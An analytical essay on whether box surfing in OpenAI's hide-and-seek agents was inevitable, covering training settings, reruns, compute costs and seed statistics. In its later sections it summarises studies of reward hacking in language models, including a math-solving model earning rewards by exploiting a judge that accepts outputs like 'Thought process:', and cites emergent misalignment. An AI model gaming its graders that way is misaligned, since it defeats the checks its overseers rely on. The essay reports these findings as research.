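OpenAI described the two failures differently in its paper and its announcement. It wrote in the paper that the experiments with small batches "never converged", and in the announcement that they "never reached stage 4 in the allotted number of episodes". The second claim is weaker because it covers only the games that were played, so it would still be true if a run needed twice as many games to reach stage 4. "Never converged" has no such limit, and a reader could take it to mean that small batches can't produce ramp defense at all.

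The two statements probably describe the same result. In the same paragraph of the announcement, OpenAI uses "convergence" for the time it takes to reach stage 4, so "never converged" may just mean that the runs ended before reaching stage 4. The announcement doesn't give the episode limit, so it's hard to tell how much the small batches slowed learning. VentureBeat gave a figure of 132.3 million episodes for the default model. If the limit was 500 million, small batches made learning at least 3.8 times slower, but if it was 200 million, they may have made it only about 1.5 times slower.

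### A value function without hidden information

The value function is a second network that estimates how much more reward an agent will get, which the training algorithm uses to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. It is used only during training and doesn't choose moves. In the main experiment it received the full state of the arena, including objects and other agents that the agent itself couldn't see.

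Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a value function limited to what each agent could see. With the same amount of computing, these agents never got past ramp use, the third stage.

It makes sense that ramp defense would suffer. A hider locks a ramp early in the game and then sits in a shelter, where it can't see the seekers. Suppose a seeker is pushing a loose ramp towards the shelter in one game, and both ramps are locked at the far edge in another. The two games may look much the same from inside the shelter, so a value function with only the hider's view has to give them similar estimates unless the agent's memory helps. A value function with the full view can give the first game a lower estimate, because the hider there is about to lose points. That gives the algorithm a cleaner signal that locking the ramps was worthwhile, long before the seeker arrives.

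The same should apply to surf defense, where hiders have to lock boxes against an attack they can't see. The effect on surfing itself is less clear, because a seeker on a box can see the box and the ramp it has just climbed, though it may not know where the hiders are.

This result is a stronger example of dependence than the batch-size result, because it doesn't concern how much the agents practised. They had the same compute and played the same game, but stopped one stage before ramp defense. Compute was still limited, though, so a run that would have reached ramp defense with three times as much would have looked the same when it ended as a run that would never have reached it.

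### Boxes, locks and network size

Baker and colleagues also report that changes to the minimum number of elongated boxes, or to the choice between individual and team locks, could "drastically increase" the experience agents needed to progress, but they don't say by how much.

Elongated boxes are useful for building because one can close a gap that would otherwise take several square boxes. With fewer elongated boxes, hiders would probably take longer to discover that forts work, which would delay every later stage.

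The locks are a less obvious case. In the main game, any teammate can undo a lock. *SRL* (2023), a paper on a training system that later ran the same game, also describes this rule. With individual locks, only the agent that locked a box can unlock it. If one hider locks a box in the wrong place, its partner can't correct the mistake, and hiders presumably make this mistake often early in training.

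Network size had a similar effect. If the larger network's 2.2-fold gain in efficiency also applied to box surfing, and that network started surfing after 300 million episodes, the smaller one would start after 660 million. A researcher who stopped both at 500 million would record surfing only in the larger network.

These changes delay the stages but don't make surfing impossible. Surfing came so late in the main experiment that a drastic delay would push it past the end of the published graph. The changes could therefore easily decide whether surfing appears within a fixed training budget.

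### Games that leave no room for surfing

The paper also describes variants in which the agents ended up with strategies other than box surfing. Most are weaker evidence of fragility than they first appear, because a seeker can't surf without a ramp to climb and a loose box to ride, and it has no reason to surf if there's an easier way into the hiders' shelter.

In the simpler arena, which Baker and colleagues call the quadrant environment, the hiders use a room in one corner. The agents reached four stages there. Ramps can't be locked in this version, so the hiders can't fix one in place at the edge. If they pull the ramp into their room, the seekers have nothing to climb, and if they leave it outside, a seeker can push it to the wall and doesn't need a box. Box surfing is therefore either impossible or unnecessary, and a thousand runs with different seeds would probably end the same way.

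Later researchers' versions of this arena also leave little or no room for surfing. In the version used by Chen and colleagues, the hiders sometimes push the ramp far from the wall and lock it there, which is the situation that surfing seekers exploited in the main game. But this version has only one box, so once the hiders have used it to close their room, the seeker has nothing to ride. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of how to choose training environments automatically, used a version with two boxes that both start inside the room. Once the hiders have barricaded themselves in, the wall separates the seekers from both boxes.

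Baker and colleagues also tried games with food. One produced four stages, and in another, where the hiders had to protect the food, they learned to trap the seekers in a corner. Some of the food games list only elongated boxes and no ramps. Boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so surfing is impossible in those games, regardless of chance. Food also changes the score, so seekers may gain more from pursuing it than from looking over walls.

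These variants show that a small change to the rules can remove box surfing altogether, which supports the claim that it depends on the design. They can't show that surfing is rare where the rules permit it, so it would be a mistake to count any of them as a failure to reach it.

### Other ways for the hiders to win

The trapped seekers suggest that hiders might also be able to wall seekers in during the main game, where they have boxes they can lock and 96 frames in which the seekers can't move. This would block a seeker's view just as well as walling in the hiders. It would be hard with three seekers at random positions, but it seems feasible with one. If the hiders in some run had settled on this strategy, the seekers would have been shut away from the ramps and boxes and would have had little chance to learn surfing. The strategy isn't one of the paper's six stages, so either the hiders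 never found it or it never worked well enough to last.

Hiders found other solutions during development, such as running endlessly, which OpenAI stopped with a penalty. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, adds that the hiders ran backward, holding a wall between themselves and the seekers. Hiders that never stop running don't build shelters, and the later stages can't begin without shelters.

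Hiders removing ramps is a greater threat to surfing. Benson describes agents pushing ramps out through the outer walls at certain angles. This would be the perfect ramp defense for the hiders, because no ramps would be left to lock or climb. Two runs with the same rules could then end differently by chance. Seekers could eventually surf from ramps that the hiders had locked at the edge, but they would be stuck for good if the hiders had pushed them out. OpenAI's list of surprising behaviors doesn't specify whether the final version of the game still allowed this, or how often hiders did it.

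*AI Finds A Way* uses the case to show that designing an environment is often an iterative process. This bears on the claim that surfing was bound to appear, because it appeared in a game that the researchers had already revised to stop agents from winning in ways they didn't want. If they had noticed surfing in an early build and disliked it as much as endless running, they could have removed it too, and the published sequence would probably have ended with ramp defense.

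### What the designers expected

Baker and colleagues write that they originally believed ramp defense would be the last stage. The first four strategies hadn't surprised them, according to Quanta Magazine, and they had predicted chasing, hiding and fort building.

This is good evidence that surfing was hard to predict. The team's predictions worked for strategies that would also make sense in a real room with real boxes, but failed where the simulator differs from one. Knowing each rule wasn't enough, because the rules combine in far too many ways for anyone to think through.

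The researchers' surprise is weak evidence about how often surfing happens, since they would have been surprised even if every seed had reached it. It would be stronger evidence if they had already watched many long runs. If they had trained 20 runs to 400 million games, for example, and seen nothing new after ramp defense, their belief that it was the last stage would have been based on experience, and the first surfing seeker would have been a real exception. But if their earlier runs had ended soon after ramp defense, they would have been relying on intuition about the game. Neither the paper nor the interviews specify which was the case. The second seems more likely to me, but that's a guess.

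### Changing the settings and changing the seed

The main reply to this case is that nearly all of the evidence compares different settings. It shows that the outcome depends on the design, but not how much runs with the same settings vary.

We can separate the variation due to seeds exactly from the variation due to the design. If we score each run 1 when it reaches box surfing and 0 when it doesn't, and call the success rate in a given setting p, the variance of all the results is the sum of two terms. The average of p(1 - p) across settings is the part due to the seeds, and the variance of p between settings is the part due to the design.

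When two settings have equal numbers of runs and half of all runs surf, the variance in whether a run surfs is 0.25. If every run surfs in one setting and none does in the other, all of that variance comes from the difference in design between the settings. If half the runs surf in each setting, all of it comes from the seeds.

One run per setting can't show whether a difference in outcome comes from the design or from chance. If the success rate is 50 percent in both settings, there's a 50 percent chance that one run reaches box surfing and the other doesn't, which would look like an effect of the design. Baker and colleagues don't report how many runs each failure is based on, so even the evidence that box surfing depends on the design is weaker than it sounds.

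The batch-size result probably holds despite this objection. If 80 percent of runs reached ramp defense whatever the batch size, and OpenAI trained one run at each size, both small-batch runs would fail only 4 percent of the time. The failures also occurred only at the two smallest sizes, which supports the result.

The missing measurement could resemble the graphs of ramp movement in *AutoDIME*, which average at least eight seeds for each training method and show the standard error. The standard error is the spread between seeds divided by the square root of their number, so with eight seeds the spread is about 2.8 times the error shown. These graphs come from the quadrant environment, so they cover ramp use and ramp defense but can't include surfing.

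Sensitivity to design gives some indirect reason to expect differences between seeds. Runs with batches of 32,000 chunks reached ramp defense within the episodes allowed, but runs with 16,000 did not. Near the threshold between those sizes, chance could decide whether a run reaches ramp defense in time, so runs that differ only in seed would probably have different outcomes, though they should mostly agree well above it. The larger batch sizes seem to be well above the threshold for ramp defense, since going beyond 32,000 made little difference to the number of games needed. OpenAI published no such comparison for box surfing, so the main experiment could have been well above the threshold for that stage or close to it.

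## What one seed cost, and what later reruns report

OpenAI published training figures only up to ramp defense. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the default model had 1.6 million parameters and trained on batches of 64,000 chunks. It took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion frames) to reach ramp defense. Box surfing came much later, so we have to extrapolate to estimate how much training a full run took.

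### From 34 hours to five days

At that speed, the agents finished about 3.9 million episodes an hour, or 1,080 a second. The table shows how long the later parts of a run would take if the speed stayed the same.

| Point in training | Episodes | Frames | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp defense (published) | 132.3 million | 31.7 billion | 34 hours |
| Box surfing begins (time extrapolated) | 380 million | 91 billion | 98 hours |
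| End of the published graph (time extrapolated) | 500 million | 120 billion | 128 hours, or 5.4 days |

A constant speed is a reasonable assumption, because the network, the batch size and the length of a game don't change during a run. The speed may still vary somewhat, because physics simulators slow down when many objects touch, and the agents handle objects differently at each stage.

Bowen Baker's account of the experiment fits the extrapolation well. He told Benson that the agents completed their games within five days, with around 4,000 games running in parallel. Benson puts the total at nearly 500 million. This works out at roughly 4.2 million games an hour, about 7 percent faster than the speed up to ramp defense, and rounding could easily account for the difference. The number of parallel games is plausible too. To finish 1,080 games a second with 4,000 in progress, each game has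 to take 3.7 seconds, or about 65 frames per second. (The line under the article's headline gives 4,000 as the total number of games, which is a mistake.)

The gap between these 132.3 million episodes and the 110 million implied by the stage timings equals a little under six hours of training. It may come from different runs or from different criteria for ramp defense. If runs differ that much, the time to box surfing is less certain. A run that was 20 percent slower throughout would start surfing after about 117 hours instead of 98. Its hiders would learn surf defense at around 550 million episodes, based on Quanta Magazine's figure of 458 million for the faster run. That is about 142 hours into training, past the end of the published graph. A five-day limit would stop the slower run at about 467 million episodes, a few hours after its seekers began surfing.

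Three runs of 500 million episodes each total 1.5 billion episodes and 360 billion frames. They would take 16 days if run one after another on the same machines. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is above 90 percent would require 29 runs, all of them successful. Those runs would total 14.5 billion episodes and about 3.5 trillion frames, and would take 155 days one after another. A laboratory could run all 29 at once in 5.4 days, but it would need 29 times as many machines.

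### What OpenAI didn't disclose

These hours can't be converted into money or processor time because OpenAI didn't publish how much hardware it used. Baker and colleagues report that machines with ordinary processors (CPUs) played the games with the latest version of the network and calculated the training targets. These machines sent the results to a buffer that held 320,000 chunks. The training algorithm then made 60 small updates to the network, each from 64,000 chunks, before the next round.

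OpenAI's paper doesn't specify how many CPU machines played the games, what kind of processors updated the network or what any of it cost. The researchers who built *SRL*, a training system that later ran the same game, also noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed its computing resources. They could compare their speed with OpenAI's but not their efficiency, since a 34-hour run costs far more on 10,000 processor cores than on 1,000.

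The number of games is a better measure of how much experience the agents needed, but it understates the computation. If all team sizes are equally common, an average game has four agents. Over 500 million games, the network then chooses about 480 billion sets of actions, and learning from them takes more computation.

The same designs can also rank differently when training is measured in games rather than hours. Baker and colleagues compared their network with a simpler one that had a similar number of parameters but no self-attention, a component that lets the network relate the objects and agents in a scene to each other. The version with self-attention needed fewer games to reach ramp defense but slightly more time, because each decision took more computing. Larger batches saved a lot of time by reducing the number of updates, but hardly reduced the number of games. Limiting training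 by hours instead of games would therefore favor different settings, and could change which runs end before box surfing.

### What outsiders received

OpenAI released the code for the game but kept its training system, *rapid*, private. *Rapid* spread the games and the learning over many machines, and OpenAI had also used it to train its agents for the video game Dota 2. The paper gives the settings of the learning algorithm and the sizes of the network's layers, so another group could write its own version. The hard part is getting thousands of simultaneous games to feed one learner without long delays.

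Users noticed the gap. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/multi-agent-emergence-environments issues and pull requests* lists titles such as "Question on training procedure" and "How to training agents". Other users asked about memory requirements or had trouble loading the trained policy. On May 7, 2024, more than four years after the release, a user asked whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training, according to OpenAI's *Issues* page on GitHub, which hosts the code.

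None of the titles mentions a successful rerun. This is weak evidence that nobody managed one, since people who get software working have little reason to post about it. Many of the problems are ordinary installation errors, which aren't evidence of whether the agents would learn. But the questions do show that several users expected to train agents and couldn't work out how from the release.

### A rerun that reached ramp defense

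*SRL* comes closest to repeating the original experiment. The researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University, used the same environment, network and algorithm settings as OpenAI, so their arenas contained everything a seeker needs for surfing. Yi Wu worked on both projects, which makes the rerun less independent but probably more faithful to the original.

Their agents reached ramp defense up to three times faster than OpenAI's when CPUs computed their actions, and up to five times faster when graphics processors (GPUs), which are better suited to running neural networks, did so. If these figures apply to OpenAI's default batch size, the 34 hours would fall to about 11 hours with CPUs and 7 with GPUs. Part of the gain came from the agents needing fewer games, which the researchers attribute to a more efficient system that learned from fresher data.

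The paper gives the hardware that OpenAI left out. The smallest setup used batches of 320,000 time steps, equal to 32,000 of OpenAI's ten-step chunks, which was the smallest batch with which OpenAI's agents had reached ramp defense. Learning ran on four Nvidia A100 data-center GPUs. The games ran in 1,920 processes when CPUs computed the actions, or in 480 when eight smaller RTX 3090 GPUs did. OpenAI's default batch was twice as large, so the equivalent setup would have twice as many GPUs and processes.

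The researchers also doubled the size of the arena without lengthening the game, so hiders had to search a larger area in the same preparation time. With the same hardware, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. Doubling the hardware to more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 A100s halved that time when CPUs computed the actions.

The abstract's claim that SRL can "reproduce the same solution" as OpenAI refers to ramp defense, not box surfing. The paper describes hide-and-seek as having four stages, measures the time to the fourth, and doesn't mention the two later ones, box surfing and the defense against it. It also doesn't give the number of seeds for hide-and-seek, although the researchers used five in their Atari and football tests.

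We therefore can't count these runs as failures to reach surfing. At OpenAI's pace, seekers needed roughly another 250 to 270 million games after ramp defense to start surfing, and comparing training speeds doesn't require training that long. SRL is good evidence that another system can reproduce the first four stages in the main environment, but it doesn't change what we know about how reliably runs reach the fifth, box surfing.

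### Smaller versions of the game

Chen and colleagues' agents also reached ramp defense, but in the one-box arena, where seekers have nothing to surf on. Two hiders played against one seeker, each game lasted 80 steps instead of 240, and every agent could see the whole arena.

Unlike OpenAI's paper, the study has a numerical rule for when each stage ends, so runs can be compared without watching them. Chasing ends when the hiders' average reward reaches its lowest point, at about -20. Fort building ends when the reward peaks at about 30, and ramp use ends when it has dipped to about 25. Ramp defense is complete when the reward reaches 40. The rule works here because each new strategy clearly changes who is winning. It would be less reliable for box surfing, because the reward in OpenAI's main game kept falling even after hiders had found a defense.

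Chen and colleagues averaged their football results over three seeds but don't give a seed count for hide-and-seek. *AutoDIME*, which used a similar arena, averaged its results over at least eight seeds. Running more seeds is feasible when the game is small, but runs of these versions can't show how often training reaches box surfing.

A third group changed the game much more. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let the agents fly. They left out the ramps, because a flying seeker doesn't need one to get over a wall, and had the hiders block doors and windows with movable objects. Unlike OpenAI, they also rewarded hiders directly for closing an opening and made the arena harder in four steps.

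Their agents learned to chase and to build shelters. The researchers generously count seekers flying through windows as ramp use. They also claim that hiders learned to shelter after 2.3 million steps. OpenAI's hiders took about 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps, but the researchers treat that figure as 25 million steps. The true difference is therefore much larger than they report, and much of it probably comes from the extra rewards and the easier starting levels. The result is weak evidence of how quickly hiders would discover shelters in OpenAI's game, and no evidence about surfing.

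| Rerun | Seeds stated for hide-and-seek | Furthest stage reported | Could seekers surf? | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SRL* | None | Ramp defense | Yes, if hiders left a loose box near a ramp | Up to 5 times faster than OpenAI |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Ramp defense | No, only one box | Half the samples of ordinary self-play |
| Kamal and colleagues | None | Fort building, plus flying through windows | No ramps | Fort building after 2.3 million steps |

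### Simulators since 2023

Other researchers have used hide-and-seek to show how fast a simulator can run. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game for Madrona, an engine that runs many copies of a game on one GPU. *Madrona v0.1*, Shacklett's announcement of the engine's release, describes batches of thousands of environments running at once. The hide-and-seek version ran at more than 1.9 million steps per second, including the physics and calculating what agents can see. OpenAI's agents had played about 259,000 frames per second on an unknown number of machines.

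At Madrona's speed, a single GPU could simulate 500 million games in about 17.5 hours, or 29 runs of that size in about three weeks. These times exclude the rest of training, in which the network chooses actions and learns from the results.

More recent work hasn't filled the gap. The Stanford course lecture *High-Throughput World Simulation for Agent Training* (2025) uses OpenAI's game as its running example of what a fast simulator must handle. Despite its title, *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) describes a simulator for cooperative search rather than OpenAI's contest with boxes and ramps. That simulator can exceed 33 million steps per second with one agent on a desktop processor.

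HASE's developers found that the simulator used less than 3 percent of the training time in the setups they tested, so making it ten times faster would barely shorten training. Hide-and-seek needs more elaborate physics, so simulation would probably take a larger share, but the time spent on learning would still limit how much a faster simulator could shorten training.

A new simulator also has to reproduce the flaw that makes surfing possible. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026) shows the kind of work involved. It copied obstacle courses from the game platform Roblox into Madrona, which could run over 800,000 game steps per second on one RTX 4090 GPU, but it had to adjust Madrona's physics and character movement so that the same actions had similar results in both. For box surfing, the important details would be the force on an agent that is off the ground,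 the friction under the box and what happens when an agent grabs a box from above. If any of these differed enough, the simulator could be the reason a run never produced surfing.

None of the reruns and simulator papers discussed here reports box surfing, although somebody may have seen it without publishing the result.

### Whether cost explains the missing count

Training time was a reasonable explanation for plotting only three seeds in 2019. At the extrapolated speed, 29 runs would have occupied OpenAI's training setup for five months. But training time can't explain why OpenAI didn't publish how far each of the three runs got, because those runs had already finished and someone only had to examine them.

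OpenAI also used a lot of computing power on variants of the game. The appendix lists five versions with food, each trained on between 15 billion and 140 billion samples, for a total of 305 billion. If a sample is one frame, that is as much play as two and a half runs of 500 million games. If the researchers counted each agent's steps separately, as is also common, it is closer to half a run, since these games had five agents. Either way, testing new rules made sense for a paper about emergent behavior, but it left less computing power for repeating the main experiment.

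Computing cost is a much weaker explanation today. The SRL team's cluster had 32 A100s and 64 RTX 3090s, enough for four runs at a time with OpenAI's default batch size. Even if each run took 128 hours, as it would have at OpenAI, the cluster could finish 29 runs in about 43 days. If the fivefold speed-up held through 500 million games, they would take about nine days. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for each A100, the A100s would cost between $12,000 and $60,000, excluding the other processors. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford that, though it would be a large expense for a student project.

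The remaining obstacles are building a training system and having no reason to continue training after ramp defense. The SRL team had already built a system, but to count surfing also, it would have needed longer runs, several seeds and a record of how often seekers held a box while standing on it.

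## What a count of seeds can show about inevitability

The claim that box surfing is inevitable could mean that every training run reaches it within a fixed budget, such as 500 million episodes. It could also mean that every run would reach it eventually if training never stopped, or only that at least one run in a large research program would reach it. The same result can refute one of these claims and support another. OpenAI published no count, so the calculations below show what different possible counts would imply.

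### Every run within a fixed budget

One run that ends without surfing would refute the claim that surfing is inevitable, as long as that run had the same settings as the others. Confirming the claim is harder, because any number of successes is compatible with a success rate slightly below 100 percent, although a count can rule out some rates.

If each run independently has the same probability p of surfing by 500 million episodes, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 - p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An exact 95 percent interval excludes any value of p for which a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. For three successes in three runs, the lower limit is the value at which p³ = 0.025, about 29 percent.

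| Runs that surfed | Exact 95 percent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 to 71 percent |
| 1 of 3 | 1 to 91 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 9 to 99 percent |
| 3 of 3 | 29 to 100 percent |

These intervals are so wide that any rate between 29 and 71 percent fits all four possible results. For example, the true rate could be one in three even if all three runs surfed, or two in three even if none did. Even a perfect reading of OpenAI's dotted lines would therefore reveal little about the rate, although a single run without box surfing would disprove the strict claim.

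A laboratory would need 29 successes in 29 runs to support a rate above 90 percent with one-sided 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance that every run succeeds would be 5.2 percent for 28 runs (0.9²⁸), just above the 5 percent limit, and 4.7 percent for 29 runs. With one failure, the laboratory would need 45 successes in 46 runs.

OpenAI did sometimes use more than three seeds. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* plots three seeds for most of the separate tests given to trained agents, but six for the test in which an agent has to place boxes on marked sites, "due to higher training variance". The team may have stopped at three main runs because they looked alike. But the tests probably took much less compute than a run of 500 million episodes, which could also explain the difference.

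### Outcomes with two peaks

Three runs with similar outcomes would also be weak evidence that the seed doesn't matter. If agents learn to box surf in half of all runs, three runs will have the same outcome a quarter of the time. This matters because some abilities are either present or absent depending on the seed, rather than clustering around an average.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this with far more seeds than most studies use. They trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 seeds for each model size, and 250 for a similar counting task. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that had learned a method that works on longer numbers and those that mostly failed. The average fell between the groups, where there were few models.

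The researchers also tested whether this happens in a real language model. Training one from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They trained 80 such copies on each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the copies split into a group near zero and a group that scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around 25 percent or higher.

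At the 10 percent mixture, a researcher who trained only three copies could easily have seen three failures or three successes, and would then have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other 77. The split is more striking because the copies shared most of their weights, which made them more alike than independent runs would be. However, neither experiment involved competing agents, so neither shows whether hide-and-seek behaves the same way.

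Two seeds can be misleading too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models, with two seeds each, for emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three others showed it only with seed 200. The researchers would have found the effect in two models using seed 100 alone and in five using seed 200 alone.

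Part of that disagreement comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's rule for what counts, which required a statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base gave worse answers with both seeds, by 1.34 and 2.29 points on a ten-point scale, but only the larger difference was significant. Any count of surfing runs would also depend on the rule used if some seekers surfed often and others only occasionally.

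### Every run eventually

A run that hadn't reached box surfing when training ended at 500 million episodes might have reached it at 510 million. Statisticians call such a run censored. It counts against the claim that every run reaches surfing within a fixed training budget, but not against the claim that every run reaches it eventually.

Suppose every run reaches ramp defense at 110 million episodes, and seekers then have the same small chance of discovering surfing in each episode. The wait for surfing then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean wait is m episodes, the share of runs still without surfing after t more episodes is e^(-t/m).

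In OpenAI's stage timings, surfing appeared 270 million episodes after ramp defense, so let m be 270 million. At 500 million episodes, 390 million have passed since ramp defense, and e^(-390/270) is 0.24. About 24 percent of runs would therefore not have reached surfing by the end of the published graph, even though all of them would eventually. At one billion episodes, only 4 percent would still not have reached it.

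In this model, the chance that every run surfs by 500 million episodes is 45 percent for three runs and about 1 in 2,400 for 29 runs. A laboratory that ran the 29-run test would almost certainly see at least one run fail and reject the claim about the budget, even though surfing was inevitable in the other sense.

Suppose instead that 24 percent of runs never surf, perhaps because their hiders settle on pulling the ramps into the fort, and that all the others surf before 500 million episodes. A count at 500 million episodes can't distinguish this model from the first. It also can't rule out a mixture of the two. If 10 percent of runs never surf and the rest take 206 million episodes on average, 24 percent of all runs will again not have surfed by 500 million.

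| Episodes at which training stops | Every run surfs eventually | 10 percent never surf | 24 percent never surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 24 percent lack surfing | 24 percent | 24 percent |
| 1 billion | 4 percent | 11 percent | 24 percent |
| 2 billion | 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 24 percent |

Longer training would distinguish these models, but no number of seeds stopped at 500 million episodes could. A thousand such runs would measure the 24 percent very precisely without showing whether the failed runs needed more time or would never surf. If every run surfs eventually, with a mean wait of 270 million episodes, a run that hasn't surfed by 500 million has an 84 percent chance of doing so by one billion, compared with zero for a run that never surfs.

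A laboratory with a few failed runs would therefore learn more about eventual surfing by continuing them than by starting new ones. Another 500 million episodes takes about the same compute either way. One failed run that still hadn't surfed at one billion episodes would favour "stuck" over "slow" by a factor of about six, and two would favour it by a factor of about 40. But no finite amount of training could prove that a run will never surf, because the mean wait might be much longer than the model assumes.

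### How far to trust the waiting-time model

The mean of 270 million episodes comes from one reported timing, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether it describes one run or several. If the timing is from a single run, the exact 95 percent interval for the mean is 73 million to 10.7 billion episodes, and the share of runs without surfing at 500 million could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 96 percent. If it's the average of three runs that all reached surfing, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 74 percent. The 24 percent figure illustrates how censoring works, but it's too uncertain to quote as an estimate.

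The assumption of a constant chance per episode is also doubtful. In the model, the runs that surf before 500 million episodes wait an average of 150 million, and only 17 percent of them wait at least as long as the published run's 270 million. This weakly suggests that surfing becomes more likely as seekers get better at handling boxes and ramps, though the published run could also have been slow by chance.

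The constant-chance model also treats the first accidental surf as the discovery, but the training algorithm may need many accidental surfs before the behaviour takes hold. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured something close to this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, training a small language model to solve maths problems while a second one judged its answers. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". A model that learns to write these strings can earn rewards without solving the problems.

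The researchers calculated each string's exposure, meaning its expected number of rewarded uses per training step, by multiplying how often the untrained model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where an exploit took hold, the one with the highest exposure did so first. It took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded uses, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took.

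If surfing also needs repeated successes, runs should start surfing at more similar times. Suppose seekers need ten accidental surfs, which occur at a constant rate and take 270 million episodes on average. Then only 9 percent of runs would lack surfing at 500 million episodes, instead of 24 percent. If seekers needed a hundred, nearly every run would surf by then. The real figure would probably lie in between, because each rewarded surf makes the next more likely, so most of the wait is for the first few.

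One large difference between the experiments is that Lyu and his co-authors put the exploits into the model's earlier training on purpose, because the original model almost never wrote them. Three runs without these planted examples showed no exploit within 300 steps. Nobody planted surfing in hide-and-seek, so the agents' exposure to it would have started near zero and grown as they learned other skills. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) also found in *SimHack* that a model that cheats more before training doesn't always take up cheating sooner when other training settings change. Measuring how often seekers surf by accident at the time of ramp defense would therefore be useful, but it wouldn't determine when they discover surfing.

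Research on "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, also suggests that waits can vary much less than in an exponential model. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports how long this took in ten setups with five seeds each. The standard deviation was typically 8 percent of the mean and at most 18 percent, compared with 100 percent in an exponential model. If the wait for surfing had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 18 percent of the mean, fewer than 1 percent of runs would not have reached surfing by 500 million episodes.

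The setup with the 18 percent spread was close to the boundary between settings that lead to grokking and settings that don't, so whether a network learned the rule within its limit of 150,000 steps could depend on chance. The number of runs that succeed will depend heavily on the seeds if the limit is close to the typical waiting time, but will stay nearly the same if most runs succeed well before it. Surfing started at 380 million episodes and the graph ends at 500 million, which is a comfortable margin only if the spread is small.

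### How to report runs that stopped too soon

Researchers who leave censored runs out of an average make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose two runs start surfing at 380 and 440 million episodes and a third stops at 500 million without surfing. The average over the successful runs is 410 million, and a reader who sees only that number wouldn't know that one run hadn't surfed.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports the number of successful runs and their average time, then a second average that counts every run without the event as 50,000 epochs, the point at which training ended. This second average is called a restricted mean, and in the example with three runs it is 440 million episodes. It includes all the runs, but it understates the true mean whenever a run that was cut off would have needed longer.

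Deng and colleagues also assign the final training step to runs in which the event never happened. They trained language models on programming problems with a known loophole and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts exploited it. The main comparison covered eight training recipes with ten seeds each.

One recipe, with a lower learning rate, shows the weakness of this convention. Both the researchers' simulator and a sample of five real runs predicted its typical onset with exactly zero error, probably because few or none of its runs reached the threshold and nearly all received the same artificial value. If so, we can't tell from the zero error when those runs would have started to cheat, or whether they ever would.

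For the other recipes, a handful of seeds could establish little about timing. The researchers repeatedly split the ten runs of each recipe in half and used one half's median to predict the other's. The average error was 24 percent across all eight recipes, including the one with zero error, and 45 percent for one ordering of the problems. If hide-and-seek were about as variable, five runs could give a typical start of surfing at 380 million episodes and another five could give 470 million.

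The most useful report on hide-and-seek would list the episode at which surfing began in each run or, if it never began, the episode at which training stopped. Anyone could then count the runs that reached surfing within a given training budget, fit a waiting-time model, and see how many runs were censored, meaning that training stopped before surfing appeared.

### At least one run in a research program

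OpenAI's agents did surf, but it is an open question whether surfing should be expected at least once in a similar program started with new seeds.

If each run has probability p of producing surfing, the chance that at least one of n independent runs produces it is 1 - (1 - p)ⁿ. At a rate of one in three, that chance is about 70 percent with three runs and 98 percent with ten. Even at a rate of one in ten, it is about 95 percent with 29 runs. This is the earlier calculation with successes and failures swapped.

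If only a minority of runs surfed, then surfing was not inevitable in every run, but a program of many runs would still be likely to discover it. If one run in three surfed, for example, a single run would more likely miss the exploit than find it, so surfing in that run could reasonably be called a fluke. But a laboratory that trains dozens of runs while developing an environment should expect to see surfing.

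The same numbers matter to a designer who wants to know whether an environment contains an exploit. If one run in three finds the exploit, a single clean run is weak evidence that there is none, because two runs in three would look clean anyway. Ten clean runs would be good evidence against an exploit that common, since all ten would miss it only 2 percent of the time. They would be much weaker evidence against an exploit that one run in 20 finds, because all ten would miss it 60 percent of the time.

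The formula should count only runs that had a real chance of reaching surfing. Runs without ramps add nothing, and neither do runs that stop soon after ramp defense. If three of the ten runs were of this kind, the chance of at least one discovery would fall from 98 to 94 percent. That drop is small, but a research program could train a hundred runs and still have little chance of producing surfing if most of them were short tests.

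### Counting the last stage fairly

Each late strategy in hide-and-seek is a response to the one before it, so a run can fail to reach surf defense because the hiders didn't discover it or because the seekers never learned box surfing. A fair count of surf defense should include only the runs that reached box surfing.

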